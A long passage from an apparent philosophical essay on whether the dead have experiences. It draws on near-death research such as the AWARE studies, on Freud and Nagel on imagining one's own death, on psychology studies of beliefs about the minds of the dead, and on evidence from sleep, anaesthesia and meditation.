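Survivors of cardiac arrest can say what they experienced, if they remember it. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014) reports a four-year study of 2,060 cardiac arrests, in which researchers aimed to collect such memories systematically and check them. They interviewed 140 survivors, and 101 of these had a longer second interview. Nearly half had some memory, with themes such as fear, animals or plants, bright light, violence and family. Nine per cent had had a near-death experience, and two per cent remembered seeing and hearing actual events from their own resuscitation.

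To test reports of floating near the ceiling, the team had placed images in resuscitation areas where someone could see them only from above. Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Study* acknowledges that the images confirmed nobody's account, even though its publisher, the Society for Psychical Research, is sympathetic to such claims. One patient described events that the researchers could verify, from a time when they would not have expected his brain to be working. But they had no recording of his brain activity, so they could not check whether it was.

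The successor study, AWARE II, also monitored patients' brains. *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) reports on 567 cardiac arrests at 25 hospitals. During resuscitation, a computer displayed an image and played sounds through headphones while sensors tracked the patient's EEG and brain oxygen. Only 53 patients survived. Of the 28 who were interviewed, 11 had memories or perceptions suggesting that they had been conscious. Six of those 11 described what the team calls a *recalled experience of death*, its term for an authentic near-death experience. Three had dreamlike experiences, and two had come out of their coma during chest compressions.

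Of the 28 people, none identified the image and one identified the sound. One success is weak evidence of anything unusual, and a patient whose brain is getting some blood might be able to hear. The failure to identify the image isn't strong evidence either, because very few survivors had the kind of experience in which they might have seen it, and someone who felt she was looking down on her own body might not look at a screen. The method would need far more survivors to give a clear answer.

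AWARE II also found that some patients' brains showed more normal rhythms as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though their brain oxygen levels were very low. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* describes these rhythms as intermittent. They may be a sign of consciousness, as Parnia and colleagues suggest. If they are, experience during cardiac arrest is less mysterious than it seemed, because patients would be having experiences after chest compressions had partly restarted their brains.

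Shaw counts at least two dozen neuroscientific theories of near-death experiences and considers none entirely satisfactory. In 2025, Charlotte Martial and colleagues proposed a theory called NEPTUNE, in which a crisis in the body sets off a chain of changes in brain chemistry and in the person's psychological state, possibly as part of an evolved response to danger. Miller (2026), in *The infinity object*, also seeks an explanation in the brain's chemical messengers and compares near-death experiences with those of people on psychedelic drugs.

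Greyson's group pointed out in its reply to Borjigin that many near-death experiences happen to people whose hearts have not stopped and whose brains are getting enough blood. This is a good objection to any theory that relies on lack of oxygen alone, and it also counts against treating the experiences as a glimpse of being dead. *Self-reported near-death and near-death-like experiences in a Chinese online sample* cites similar reports from people who had only fainted, slept or meditated. If people can see the tunnel and the light and feel that they are leaving their bodies during a faint, having the same experience during a cardiac arrest is not much evidence that they visited an afterlife.

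### The claim that experience outruns the brain

Greyson and some other researchers think brain activity cannot explain certain cases. Suppose a nurse drops a tray three minutes after a man's heart has stopped. A week later he describes the tray, the noise and what the nurse said, though no one had told him about it. If his EEG was flat within 20 seconds of his heart stopping, he seems to have perceived something while his brain was doing nothing that could support perception. *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale* presents such reports, when other people have corroborated them, as a challenge to ordinary accounts of how the brain produces perception.

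The usual reply is that a patient may have a vivid dream in the seconds before losing consciousness, or hours later as the brain recovers, and afterwards place it in the middle of the arrest. Two people in AWARE II had memories from when they were emerging from coma, after the resuscitation. A mistimed dream explains a tunnel or a light better than it explains the tray, since the tray fell at a known time. To explain the tray, a sceptic has to say that the man heard staff talking about it while he was half awake, that he guessed, or that his account became more accurate as he and others retold it. All of these happen, but someone would have to show that one of them happened in his case.

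The other reply is that his brain was not as inactive as the argument assumes. An EEG goes flat within 20 seconds when no blood reaches the brain, but hospital staff normally start chest compressions when a patient's heart stops, and these move some blood to the brain. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of patients' memories after cardiac arrest, notes that some areas of the brain may have no blood flow for a time while others have low or even increased flow, so small regions could be active. Scalp electrodes can miss weak or deep activity. The man may have heard the tray because part of his brain was working.

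Greyson's group answers that the brain activity must be of the kind that scientists think conscious experience requires. This is a fair demand, because a sceptic who explains every accurate report by activity that no instrument detected makes it impossible to test in these patients whether experience depends on the brain. But a believer who argues that the brain was inactive has the same problem, because they need a recording that shows it was inactive at the time, and usually there isn't one.

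A convincing case would need a continuous recording of a silent brain, no chest compressions, and a correct report of something the patient could not have learned or guessed. Neither AWARE study has so far produced such a case. Certain operations come close to providing these conditions, because surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation at a time they choose. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* describes a first attempt to find out whether researchers can test for awareness in these patients.

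### Everyone who reports has come back

Suppose such a case did turn up, in which a woman's heart stops for six minutes, her brain shows no electrical activity, and she later describes an image she could only have seen from the ceiling. She says, "I was dead for six minutes." If "dead" means only that her heart had stopped, she is right. But under the British definition she was never dead, because her loss of consciousness was not permanent. Most of her brain cells were intact and would work again once blood reached them. Her report would be about a reversible cardiac arrest.

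If people can perceive things with a silent brain, that would be very important, because the main reason for thinking that the dead have no experience would be weaker than it looked. But it wouldn't show that experience continues once the brain has been destroyed. The perception may have an unexpected source that still depends on the brain being physically intact.

The limit also applies to disappointing results. Most survivors remember nothing, but people can forget experiences, particularly when a brain short of oxygen has trouble storing memories. The people who report are also a small and unusual group, only 28 out of 567 in AWARE II. The rest died, were too ill for an interview or did not give one, and nobody knows whether their last minutes were similar.

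Researchers therefore have good brain recordings mostly from patients who died and could not report anything, while the reports come mostly from survivors whose brains were not recorded in enough detail. Michigan Medicine's *Evidence of conscious-like activity in the dying brain*, a university statement on the study by Xu and colleagues, calls for larger studies of monitored patients who survive. These could show whether a surge of gamma activity goes with a remembered experience, but not what happens to people whose brains never recover, because those people cannot be interviewed.

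### Injury and anaesthesia

Evidence about permanent death therefore has to be indirect, and the most important comes from people who are not dying. An anaesthetist can usually make a patient drowsy with a small dose of a drug and unresponsive with a larger one, and the patient wakes as the drug wears off. A stroke at the back of the brain can blind a person with healthy eyes, and damage elsewhere can take away the ability to recognise faces or form new memories. Experience depends on the brain as a whole, and particular kinds depend on particular parts of it.

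This is true even when people seem to leave their bodies. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which doctors treating epilepsy reliably produced an out-of-body experience by stimulating a region on the right side of the brain, near where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Seizures can cause similar episodes. These patients were alive, and activity in their brains made them feel that they were outside their bodies. This doesn't show that every out-of-body experience is false, but the feeling of being outside the body is not evidence that a person has left it.

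Applying this evidence to death requires extrapolation. If losing part of the brain's activity takes away part of a person's experience, and a drug that disrupts enough of that activity seems to take away all experience for a time, then losing all brain activity for good should take away all experience for good. The neuroscientist Anil Seth puts the general principle bluntly in Nautilus' *The Afterlife Is in Our Heads*: "No brain activity, no mental process."

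Believers in survival sometimes reply that the brain might receive consciousness from elsewhere, as a radio receives a broadcast. Damage to the radio spoils the sound, but the broadcast continues. This view fits all the evidence from injuries, so injuries alone cannot refute it. But its believers must accept that a woman with a damaged visual cortex does not see, although her soul is still there, and that a man whose brain can no longer store memories does not remember his morning. That leaves the view open to Olson's argument from the blow to the head, unless they expect God to restore what the brain used to do.

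Leaving miracles aside, the evidence favours the view that the dead have no experience. It is much less clear when experience stops. A dying person's brain may stay active, and perhaps conscious, for longer than doctors once assumed, and chest compressions may temporarily restore awareness in someone who looks dead. But once the brain cells can no longer recover, the person has lost the kind of brain activity that every experience anyone has been able to check seems to depend on.

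## Whether we can imagine being dead

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, argued in *Reflections on War and Death* (1915) that nobody can imagine their own death, because whenever we try, "we find that we survive ourselves as spectators". For example, a woman who pictures her funeral sees her own coffin and her sister crying as if she were watching from the back of the church.

In the next sentence Freud drew a much larger conclusion, that "at bottom no one believes in his own death". He could mean that we cannot picture a world without us, that we cannot imagine being dead from the inside, or that we cannot really believe that we will die. Only the second claim is plainly true, and we cannot imagine dreamless sleep from the inside either.

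### Picturing a world without us

The woman sees her imagined church from somewhere, but a scene can have a point of view without having a person at that point. When a film shows a locked room from a corner of the ceiling, nobody in the audience thinks a character is up there. Similarly, the woman can sit at her kitchen table and picture a herd of dinosaurs crossing a river without imagining herself on the riverbank.

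Some philosophers would say that she is there after all. Kendall Walton and several others think that all imagining is imagining of oneself, according to Philosophy Talk's *Am I in Everything I Imagine?* The article discusses whether someone who imagines another life must imagine *herself* being different, or can simply imagine being different. Even if Walton is right, the woman is present at her imagined funeral only as she is present when she imagines the dinosaurs, and nobody concludes from this that she cannot imagine a time before there were people.

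Freud repeats a joke about a husband who tells his wife, "If one of us dies I shall move to Paris." Freud took the remark as a sign of a hidden wish for her death. The joke is also funny because the husband has not considered that he might be the one who dies. But if his wife pointed this out, he would understand her at once and could picture her in Paris without him. We can think about a world without us, even though we may seldom do so.

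### Imagining it from the inside

We can imagine ourselves swimming from the outside, by picturing a swimmer with our face, or from the inside, by imagining the cold water and the pull of our arms. We can imagine ourselves dead only from the outside. In his essay *Death* (1970), Nagel attributes this to the "banal" reason that there is nothing to imagine. The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno tried to imagine being dead and reported "the most tormenting dizziness", as the psychologist Jesse Bering quotes him in Scientific American's *Never Say Die*.

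Nagel points out that it is equally impossible to imagine being totally unconscious, although we can easily picture ourselves unconscious from the outside. He used this against a popular explanation of the fear of death, that people try to imagine what being dead is like, fail, and decide that it must be mysterious and terrifying. If this were right, people should dread unconsciousness under a general anaesthetic in the same way. Many patients do worry about surgery, but few of them mind the hour without experience, provided that they wake up. Being unable to imagine death from the inside therefore does not fully explain why people fear it.

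Trying to imagine being dead can still feel blocked in a peculiar way. The philosopher Shaun Nichols wrote that whenever he tries, he ends up imagining himself as someone who can see, or at least knows, that he is gone. In *Imagination and immortality*, Nichols (2007) considers Freud's explanation of this obstacle problematic and looks for a better one in general theories of how imagination works.

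According to theories of this kind, the mind uses much the same mechanisms for imagining as for believing. Someone who imagines knocking over a full teacup also imagines a wet table, without having to decide to, because she would infer that the table was wet if the cup really fell. Nobody can correctly believe "I do not exist", so if imagination uses the same inferences, the thought should fail there too. This would explain why Nichols could easily imagine that Shaun Nichols does not exist in 2150 but would struggle to imagine "I do not exist", although both could describe the same situation.

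The word "I" also makes it easy to imagine surviving. Omoge (2023), in *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity*, discusses Nichols's view that the concept carries very little information about what one is. It picks out whoever is thinking, without specifying anything else about them, even their body. A man can therefore imagine being Napoleon, or being a disembodied point of view floating above his own coffin. Nichols argues in *Imagination and the I* that some of our reactions to first-person thought experiments are not a reliable guide to what the self is. The fact that the man can easily imagine floating but cannot imagine being nothing gives him no evidence about which will happen.

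### Why death is not dark

People who try to imagine being dead often picture darkness. In *Immortality of the Soul as an Intuitive Idea* (Pereira, Faísca and de Sá-Saraiva, 2012), a 24-year-old man said he saw darkness, "as if I was locked in a room without any light", but could at least still hear himself thinking.

The philosopher Paul Edwards criticised this picture in a 1969 paper, *Existentialism and Death*, which Thomas Clark describes in *Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity* (1994), an article for The Humanist. Edwards collected examples of the picture from Shakespeare, Seneca, Heine, Bertrand Russell, James Baldwin and others, including Swinburne's description of death as "eternal night". He objected that death is not a state we end up in after dying. A night, however, is a state someone can be in, and a sleepless person can wait for it to end.

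A woman lying awake in an unlit room experiences darkness. Her eyes are working, and she would notice if someone opened the door. If she were in a coma, the room would not look dark to her, or look any way at all. She would not find the coma silent or empty either, because noticing the absence of sound, or of all experience, is itself an experience.

It is easy to mistake being dead for an experience of nothingness because "he experienced nothing" can mean either that he had no experiences or that he had an experience of nothingness. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice says she can see nobody on the road, and the White King wishes he had eyes good enough to see Nobody at such a distance. The King treats "nobody" as the name of a person, and someone who expects to experience nothingness after death similarly treats "nothing" as the name of something to be experienced.

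Clark finds an example of someone imagining death as a state he would be in. The novelist Anthony Burgess, who was over seventy, wrote in his memoirs of the "approaching blackness". He had started to learn Japanese and thought he had left it too late, and he asked how anyone could die in peace "carrying vast ignorance into a state of total ignorance". His regret about not learning Japanese makes sense, since he would never read the books. But he would not be in a state of total ignorance after his death, because only someone who could have known something can be ignorant of it.

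Clark goes too far with some of his other examples. Isaac Asimov said that when he died there would "just be nothingness", and Clark objects that nothingness is not something that could *be*. Asimov could have accepted the objection, said instead that he would have no more experiences, and kept the same opinion about death. Poets who call death a night may also mean only that life has ended.

Not everyone who expects nothingness imagines experiencing it. In *The view from nowhere*, Nagel (1986) assumes that death is "nothing, and final". He describes the expectation of nothingness as a startling and often frightening experience, very different from the familiar knowledge that one has a limited number of years left. This need not involve Edwards's mistake, because Nagel has the expectation while he is alive, and he expects his experiences to stop. Similarly, a musician who is losing her hearing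 may suddenly take in that she will never hear the cello again, without supposing that deafness has a sound.

Nagel thinks the shock of contemplating one's own death comes from a clash between two ways of seeing oneself. One person's disappearance is a small and ordinary event from the outside, but from the inside it is the end of everything that person could ever see or do. Nagel called death "the ultimate subject-object gap", in a passage that Tallis quotes in *Death & The Philosopher*. Tallis himself writes of the Nothing that awaits us, then corrects himself by saying that it does not even await us.

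### Believing it anyway

People can believe things that they cannot imagine from the inside. Most people easily believe that they were in dreamless sleep last night, although they cannot imagine what it was like. Belief does not require a mental image either. Descartes noted that we can understand what a thousand-sided figure is, although we cannot form a mental image of it that differs from our image of a figure with slightly fewer sides.

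Freud had a separate argument for his claim that nobody believes in their own death. He thought that the unconscious consists of impulses and cannot represent a negative, so it cannot take in death, which is the absence of life, and behaves as if it were immortal. He suggested that this explains many soldiers' courage. *Death and Psychoanalysis*, on the reference site No Subject, warns against confusing this claim with the one about spectators, which it treats as a point of logic. The claim about the unconscious is psychological and hard to test. If a woman says that she believes she will die and has paid for her own cremation, Freud can answer that she does not believe it unconsciously. He needs evidence for that other than the difficulty of imagining death, which would exist whatever her unconscious contained.

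More plausibly, a death that we cannot picture from the inside would be harder to accept, but not impossible. A passage quoted in The Marginalian (2013) argues that we accept a possibility more readily if we can imagine it. For example, we believe that playing with matches could burn the house down partly because we can picture the fire. Nichols similarly thinks that the obstacle to imagining our non-existence makes belief in immortality easier, but not inevitable.

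People's feelings can also differ from their stated beliefs. Nichols and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the self*, compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics most firmly denied that a lasting self exists, yet reported the greatest fear of the self being annihilated. This is some evidence against Freud's view, since people who fear annihilation seem to regard it as a real prospect. But it fits his broader suspicion that what we sincerely say about death may have little influence on how we feel about it.

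### What people say about a dead man

Pereira and colleagues tested Freud's spectator claim by interviewing 40 adults in Lisbon, aged 20 to 30, and asking them to close their eyes and imagine what it is like to die and be dead. Of the 40, 23 did not believe in any afterlife. Thirty participants imagined a self that continued, and 17 felt that they were watching their own death as spectators. Only nine imagined the absence of any self. All nine were non-believers, but the other 14 non-believers imagined themselves continuing.

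This supports Freud's observation as a description of what many people do. But the researchers had asked what being dead is *like*, and anyone trying to give a helpful answer has to describe something. When people said only "everything dark" or "people crying", the interviewer could then ask what they would be like in a life after death, whatever they believed.

In a study published in 2002, Bering asked students about someone else's death. They read about a man called Richard, who died instantly when his vehicle hit a utility pole. The story described what had been on his mind just before the crash. Bering then asked whether Richard, now that he was dead, was still thinking about his wife, could still taste the breath mint he had eaten, and wanted to be alive. The students also chose a statement describing their own views about death. Bering called them *extinctivists* if they chose the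 statement that a person's soul, or conscious personality, ceases permanently when the body dies.

Extinctivists should have said no to every question. But they treated Richard's mind as still working in 32% of their answers about emotions and desires and 36% of their answers about knowledge. One extinctivist found the questions silly and told Bering that of course Richard knows he is dead, because there is no afterlife and Richard sees that now.

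Bering's explanation is the *simulation constraint hypothesis*. To work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, we imagine being in their position and draw on our own experience. This usually works, but nobody has experienced having no experience, so we attribute conscious states of our own to the dead. The hypothesis also predicts which states we will attribute. We are often without hunger or the taste of mint, so we can imagine Richard without them, but we are never aware of having no thoughts or wishes, so we imagine that he still has them. The students did attribute thoughts, wishes and feelings to him much more readily than hunger or taste.

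Some of the answers have simpler explanations. Someone who says that Richard wants to be alive may mean that he was a man with every reason to live. People who say that a dead grandfather wants his watch to go to the eldest child are usually talking about his will. The figures are also shares of answers, not of people. About two thirds of the extinctivists' answers on feelings and knowledge agreed with their stated belief.

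The scholar of religion Ilkka Pyysiäinen, whom Pereira and colleagues cite, raised a more specific objection. He pointed out that we often notice the absence of particular desires and emotions. A man on holiday, for example, knows what it is like not to be angry and not to want anything. By Bering's reasoning, he should therefore be able to imagine Richard without anger, though not without any experience at all.

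The Lisbon interviews also gave evidence against Bering's hypothesis. Of the 40 people, 31 described their dead selves as able to see. The hypothesis predicts that sight would be among the experiences people were most likely to say end at death, because everyone knows what it is like to shut their eyes. People's views about the body predicted their answers better. They rated 25 experiences, and the less they thought an experience depended on the body, the more likely they were to say it could continue after death (the correlation was −0.71). One woman thought she might hear sounds after death but not music, because she would not have a radio. However, the sample was small and included only young adults, and imagining one's own death may differ from answering questions about Richard.

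### Feelings before birth

Robbins and Jack (2006), in *An unconstrained mind*, argued that we cannot imagine the blank before our lives from the inside any more than the one after. If this kind of limit produces belief in an afterlife, it should also produce belief in what they called a "beforelife". But many people who expect to survive death do not believe they were conscious before they were conceived. They thought that a *lack* of constraints on how we imagine the minds of the dead explains belief in an afterlife better. When a living friend falls asleep or changes her mind, what she does can correct our ideas about what she is thinking, but nothing a dead friend does can show that we are wrong to imagine her thinking.

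The psychologists Natalie Emmons and Deborah Kelemen later found that many children believe they had some mental life before they were conceived. In a study published in 2014, they interviewed 283 children in Ecuador, aged 5 to 12, some from a city and others from an indigenous Shuar community in the Amazon basin. They showed the children pictures of a baby, of its mother while pregnant, and of its mother before the pregnancy, and asked what the children themselves had been able to do and feel at each of those times. The children generally said that before conception they had no eyes and could not see, think or remember, but many said that they had feelings and wishes. Some said they had been happy that they would soon meet their mother, or sad to be away from their family.

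This answers part of the objection, because belief in a beforelife is not as rare as Robbins and Jack supposed, at least among children. But it doesn't fit Bering's hypothesis very well either. If the children couldn't imagine being without experience, they should have had as much trouble imagining themselves without thoughts as without feelings, but they imagined themselves without thoughts quite easily. They seem to have believed that wanting and feeling are the most basic things a person does. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why so many people keep their belief in an afterlife as adults but give up their belief in a beforelife.

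### How someone died

Doyle and Gray found in *How people perceive the minds of the dead* (2020) that the way a person died affects the mental states others attribute to them. It should make little difference if people simply attributed their own conscious states to the dead. Doyle and Gray ran seven studies, mostly online with American volunteers, who rated statements such as "In some way, he still has emotions and feelings" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

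In the first study, 111 people looked at photographs of men in hospital beds and read that each had died seconds later. They saw more mind in a dead man whose eyes had been open (4.32) than in one whose eyes had been closed (3.74). In the second study, six experiments with written stories, people saw more mind in someone who had died awake rather than in a coma, lucid rather than with dementia, in pain rather than painlessly, on hallucinogens rather than sedatives, or dreaming rather than in deep sleep. The largest difference was between a patient who had died of ALS, paralysed but fully aware, and one who had died in a persistent vegetative state (4.44 against 3.34).

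Doyle and Gray worried that people might be taking "in some way" loosely, so in the third study they removed those words and reminded everyone that the man was dead. They also mentioned his state of mind equally often in both versions of the story. In one version he came out of a coma shortly before he died, and in the other he fell into one. The difference remained among 336 people, but the scores fell to 2.64 and 2.17. On average, people who took the statements literally disagreed that the dead man had a mind, though a little less if he had been awake at the end.

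In the later studies, whether the man had died conscious mattered more than whether he had feared death, and the vividness of his life did not fully explain the effect. People also gave more moral weight to the last wishes of someone who had died conscious. The effect appeared even among visitors standing beside graves in a two-hundred-year-old cemetery. Doyle and Gray call it the *conservation of consciousness*, though only other people's impression of a mind lasts.

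These results suggest that people often start from the last picture they have of the person. Bering's related idea of *person permanence* is that we assume people are still somewhere when we can't see them. From Belfast, he assumes that his friend Ginger is somewhere in New Orleans, perhaps walking her poodle, and he thinks this habit continues when a friend dies. Hodge goes further in *Cognitive Foundations of Afterlife Beliefs* (2010), arguing that neither Bering's hypothesis nor Nichols's obstacle can explain why we believe that *others* survive. He proposes that this belief comes from our ordinary thinking about absent people. A widow who asks herself what her husband would say about the new curtains is doing what she did when he was at work, and she doesn't have to imagine being dead to do it.

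### Who asks, and where

Bering thinks that belief in a continuing mind comes naturally and that culture only adds details to it. His main evidence is a study with David Bjorklund in which 200 children aged 3 to 12 watched a puppet show where an alligator eats Baby Mouse. The youngest children understood a good deal about death, and 85% of them said that the mouse's brain no longer worked. Yet most of them also said that he was hungry or thirsty, felt better, or was still angry with his brother. Older children said such things less often, which is surprising if children learn the idea from adults. In a Spanish version of the study, the youngest children gave similar answers whether they went to a Catholic or a secular school, and only older children's answers differed by school.

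Paul Harris and Marta Giménez found that children's answers depend on how the story is told. They told children in Madrid, aged 7 to 11, about a grandparent who had died. In one version a priest said that the grandmother was with God, and in the other a doctor said that the grandfather was dead and buried. According to Scientific American, children who heard the priest's version were more likely to say that the grandparent's mind still worked.

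Rita Astuti and Harris found a similar effect in rural Madagascar, in a community that honours its ancestors. Their 2008 study used one story about a corpse and another about rituals for the dead. Most people said that death ends most functions of body and mind, but after the story about the rituals they were more willing to say that the dead man still knew and remembered things. Adults said this more often than children. Seven-year-olds consistently said that both body and mind stop, while five-year-olds' answers showed no clear pattern. Belief in a continuing mind grew stronger with age and teaching, which is nearly the reverse of what Bering would expect.

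In 2021, Clark Barrett and colleagues published a larger comparison of six populations in Western and non-Western societies. As Bering had found, people in all six were somewhat more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue after death than that bodily functions do. But for most of the questions, most people in every population said that the dead person's abilities had stopped. People everywhere can think of the dead as conscious, and a priest, a tomb or a question about Richard's wife can prompt them to do so, but this does not seem to be their usual assumption.

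### From imagination to fact

To imagine something from the inside is to imagine experiencing it, so we can't imagine a state without experience this way, whether or not such states exist. Goethe allegedly remarked that "everyone carries the proof of his own immortality within himself", perhaps reasoning that if he could not imagine his own end, he could not have one. The same reasoning would imply that no one ever sleeps without dreaming, because no one can imagine dreamless sleep from the inside.

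Someone who believes that death ends experience, but pictures it as a dark room or a funeral seen from the back of the church, is imagining a conscious observer who by their own account would not be there. If death does end experience, a person who fears lying in the dark forever fears something that will not happen to them. They may have other reasons to fear death, which correcting the picture does not remove.

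The psychology of these pictures does not settle whether anyone survives death, because explaining why people find a belief natural is not evidence that it is false. Bering calls belief in an afterlife illogical, but his students would presumably have given the same answers about Richard if souls did outlive their bodies, since the answers came from the students' minds and not from Richard's. The evidence against survival comes from what happens to experience when the brain is injured, drugged or deprived of blood.

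## Gaps in consciousness and what connects the two sides

People who think death ends experience often compare it to dreamless sleep or general anaesthesia. The comparison assumes that experience stops in those states, which is hard to establish. Sleepers and surgical patients also wake up, and philosophers disagree about what makes them the same people who lost consciousness.

### Felt and unfelt gaps

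A man faints in his armchair while listening to the radio and comes round half a minute later. If the presenter is still talking about the weather, he may never realise he fainted. The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), called such gaps unfelt. He thought fainting, epilepsy and anaesthetics could produce them, and that the experiences on either side may "meet and merge over the gap".

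James compared this to the blind spot, a small patch at the back of each eye that does not respond to light. We see no hole there because the things on either side seem to join up. He wrote that expecting consciousness to feel its interruptions would be like expecting the eye to feel a gap of silence.

Sleep usually leaves what James called a felt gap. When we wake, we know we have been unconscious and can often judge for how long. James thought we infer this from signs such as how our bodies feel, and that the inference is easy because we have practised it all our lives. So even a felt gap is not an experience of having no experience. If the radio had moved on to the football results, the man in the armchair would have noticed he had missed something, but he would still have experienced nothing during the missing half-minute.

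James also asked why the two sides of a gap seem to belong together. In his example, Peter and Paul fall asleep in the same bed, and each wakes up and resumes his own thoughts. Peter may know what Paul was thinking as they fell asleep, but he remembers his own last thoughts with a "warmth and intimacy" that his knowledge of Paul's thoughts lacks. This describes well how waking up seems to Peter, but it does not prove that he is the person who fell asleep. If someone had copied Paul's memories into Peter's brain overnight, Peter might feel the same warmth towards Paul's past.

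### Three explanations for a report of nothing

A person who wakes up and says that nothing was going through their mind may have had no experience, or may have had one and forgotten it. They may also have had an experience with so little in it that they did not think of it as one. They cannot easily tell which by thinking back, so researchers try to question people as soon as possible after the event.

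Sleep researchers wake volunteers repeatedly during the night and ask what they were experiencing just before. In *A dream EEG and mentation database*, Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of such data, covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, with recordings of their brain activity. They sorted the answers into "experience", "no experience" and "experience without recall". In the last group, also known as *white dreams*, people are sure that they were experiencing something but cannot say what. According to *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, researchers described one of the earliest known examples in 1938. White dreams suggest that a person can forget the whole content of an experience almost at once, and so might also forget having had the experience at all.

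Wong and colleagues analysed the brain recordings from six of the datasets in more detail. People reported no experience after 51 of 342 awakenings (about one in seven) from *rapid eye movement (REM) sleep*, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and after 252 of 778 awakenings (about one in three) from other stages. Across the whole database, people woken from deeper non-REM sleep were less likely to report an experience.

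The team then trained computer programs to predict from the last 30 seconds of brain activity whether a sleeper would report an experience. Given one recording that was followed by such a report and one that wasn't, the best programs identified the first about 70% of the time in REM sleep and 59% in other stages, compared with 50% for guessing. The reports are therefore somewhat related to brain activity, but the programs may have detected activity that determines whether people remember an experience rather than whether they have one.

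According to *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, repeated awakenings also break up a night's sleep and may affect both the dreams and the perceived sleep depth that the researchers are trying to measure.

### Whether dreamless sleep contains experience

Many scientists define consciousness as what disappears in dreamless sleep. In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016) call this the default view and argue that it is too simple. They define a dream as a hallucination of being present in a world, here and now. By this definition, a sleeper who has only a single image, a passing thought or a pain in the leg is having an experience but not dreaming. They leave open whether sleep also includes periods without any experience.

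This dispute is partly about what counts as a dream. Wong and colleagues, who include Windt, count an isolated image or thought as one. The harder question is whether people can have experiences in sleep without any images, thoughts or sensations. Some experienced meditators say that they have, and *Nothingness Is All There Is* (Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues, 2022) describes this state as one of "just awareness".

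Indian philosophers were already arguing about this in the first centuries CE. Evan Thompson, in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), sets out an argument from the Yoga and Advaita Vedānta schools:

1. On waking from dreamless sleep, a person can say, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything."
2. The person knows this from memory and does not have to work it out.
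3. People can remember only what they have experienced.
4. So dreamless sleep includes an experience, a peaceful awareness of nothing in particular.

The rival Nyāya school denied the second step. Its philosophers held that the sleeper infers, usually without noticing, that she knew nothing, from the fact that she was not awake and her senses and mind were shut down. James had a similar view of how we know we have slept. The Advaitins replied that failing to remember an experience does not prove that there was none. They were right, but this shows only that the sleeper might have had an experience.

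Thompson also considers the objection that people are poor judges of their own sleep. People with insomnia often say they were awake when recordings show they were asleep. He answers that the argument does not need memories of sleep to be generally reliable. If an accurate memory of dreamless sleep is even possible, then dreamless sleep can include experience. But the Nyāya philosophers would not grant that such a memory is possible, because they deny that people who report sleeping peacefully are remembering anything. Someone who wakes and says she slept peacefully may only be noticing how rested she feels.

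If the Yoga philosophers are right, dreamless sleep is a worse model for death than most people suppose. But their view would not make it more likely that the dead have experiences, because a sleeping brain, unlike a dead one, is active.

### Patients who respond and then forget

Anaesthesia seems a better model of a gap in consciousness than sleep, since a patient who stays unresponsive through surgery is presumably further from consciousness than a sleeper. But anaesthetists often give patients a muscle relaxant that stops them from moving, so a patient could be awake without anyone noticing.

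Anaesthetists can use the *isolated forearm technique* to check whether a patient under anaesthesia can respond to commands. Before giving the muscle relaxant, they inflate a cuff around the patient's upper arm so that the drug cannot reach the forearm, and they can then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded to a command at some point. Estimates vary, and *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia can teach us about consciousness, cites a rate of 5% just after doctors had inserted a breathing tube, which the researchers thought was conservative.

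Far fewer patients remember anything like this. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* (Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa, 2024) followed 300 adults who had general anaesthetics in Oman, questioning them in the recovery unit, a week later and a month later. Only one patient (0.3%) remembered being aware during the operation, though 7.6% reported dreams. These were different patients from those in the forearm studies, so we cannot compare the figures directly. But the difference is so large that many patients who squeeze a hand probably remember nothing about it. The surgical patient who concludes at noon that she was unconscious at ten may therefore be wrong.

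A patient who does not squeeze may also be having experiences. The review of ketamine distinguishes *consciousness*, which is having any experience, from *connectedness*, which is experiencing one's surroundings, and *responsiveness*, which is reacting to them. A patient dreaming about a beach is conscious but not connected, so she will not hear the anaesthetist's request. The forearm test can therefore show that a patient is probably conscious, but not that she is unconscious.

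### Meditators who report that consciousness stopped

Some advanced meditators say they can deliberately stop having experiences and start again at roughly a time they chose beforehand. Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men who said they could do this. The men were 32, 46 and 66 years old and estimated that they had meditated for at least 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours, respectively. Each spent three 15-minute sessions in a powerful brain scanner and pressed a button when he began to enter the state and again when he left it. The researchers discarded the data from the first and last minute between the two presses, in case the men were having experiences then. For comparison, the men also spent eight-minute periods silently recalling the past week or counting down from 10,000 in fives.

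All three reported experiencing nothing during the state. Their brains remained active, but activity at neighbouring points became more synchronised in some areas, including parts of the visual cortex, and less synchronised in others, including the hippocampus. Yang and colleagues conclude that consciousness can cease without a general suppression of brain activity.

This conclusion depends on what the men said afterwards, and two of the three described the state only after the data collection had ended. The hippocampus is important for forming new memories, so they may have had experiences and forgotten them. The comparison tasks also kept them busy with words and numbers, so brain activity could have differed because their minds were busier during the tasks. Earlier work on briefer episodes has similar limits. For example, van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophenomenological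 Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*, studied a single meditator.

None of these methods can establish that a particular interval contained no experience, because each ultimately relies on someone's failure to report one. Intervals without experience probably do occur, especially when the brain is electrically silent. But a person who remembers nothing from such an interval has not directly observed what being dead is like.

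### Three accounts of who wakes up

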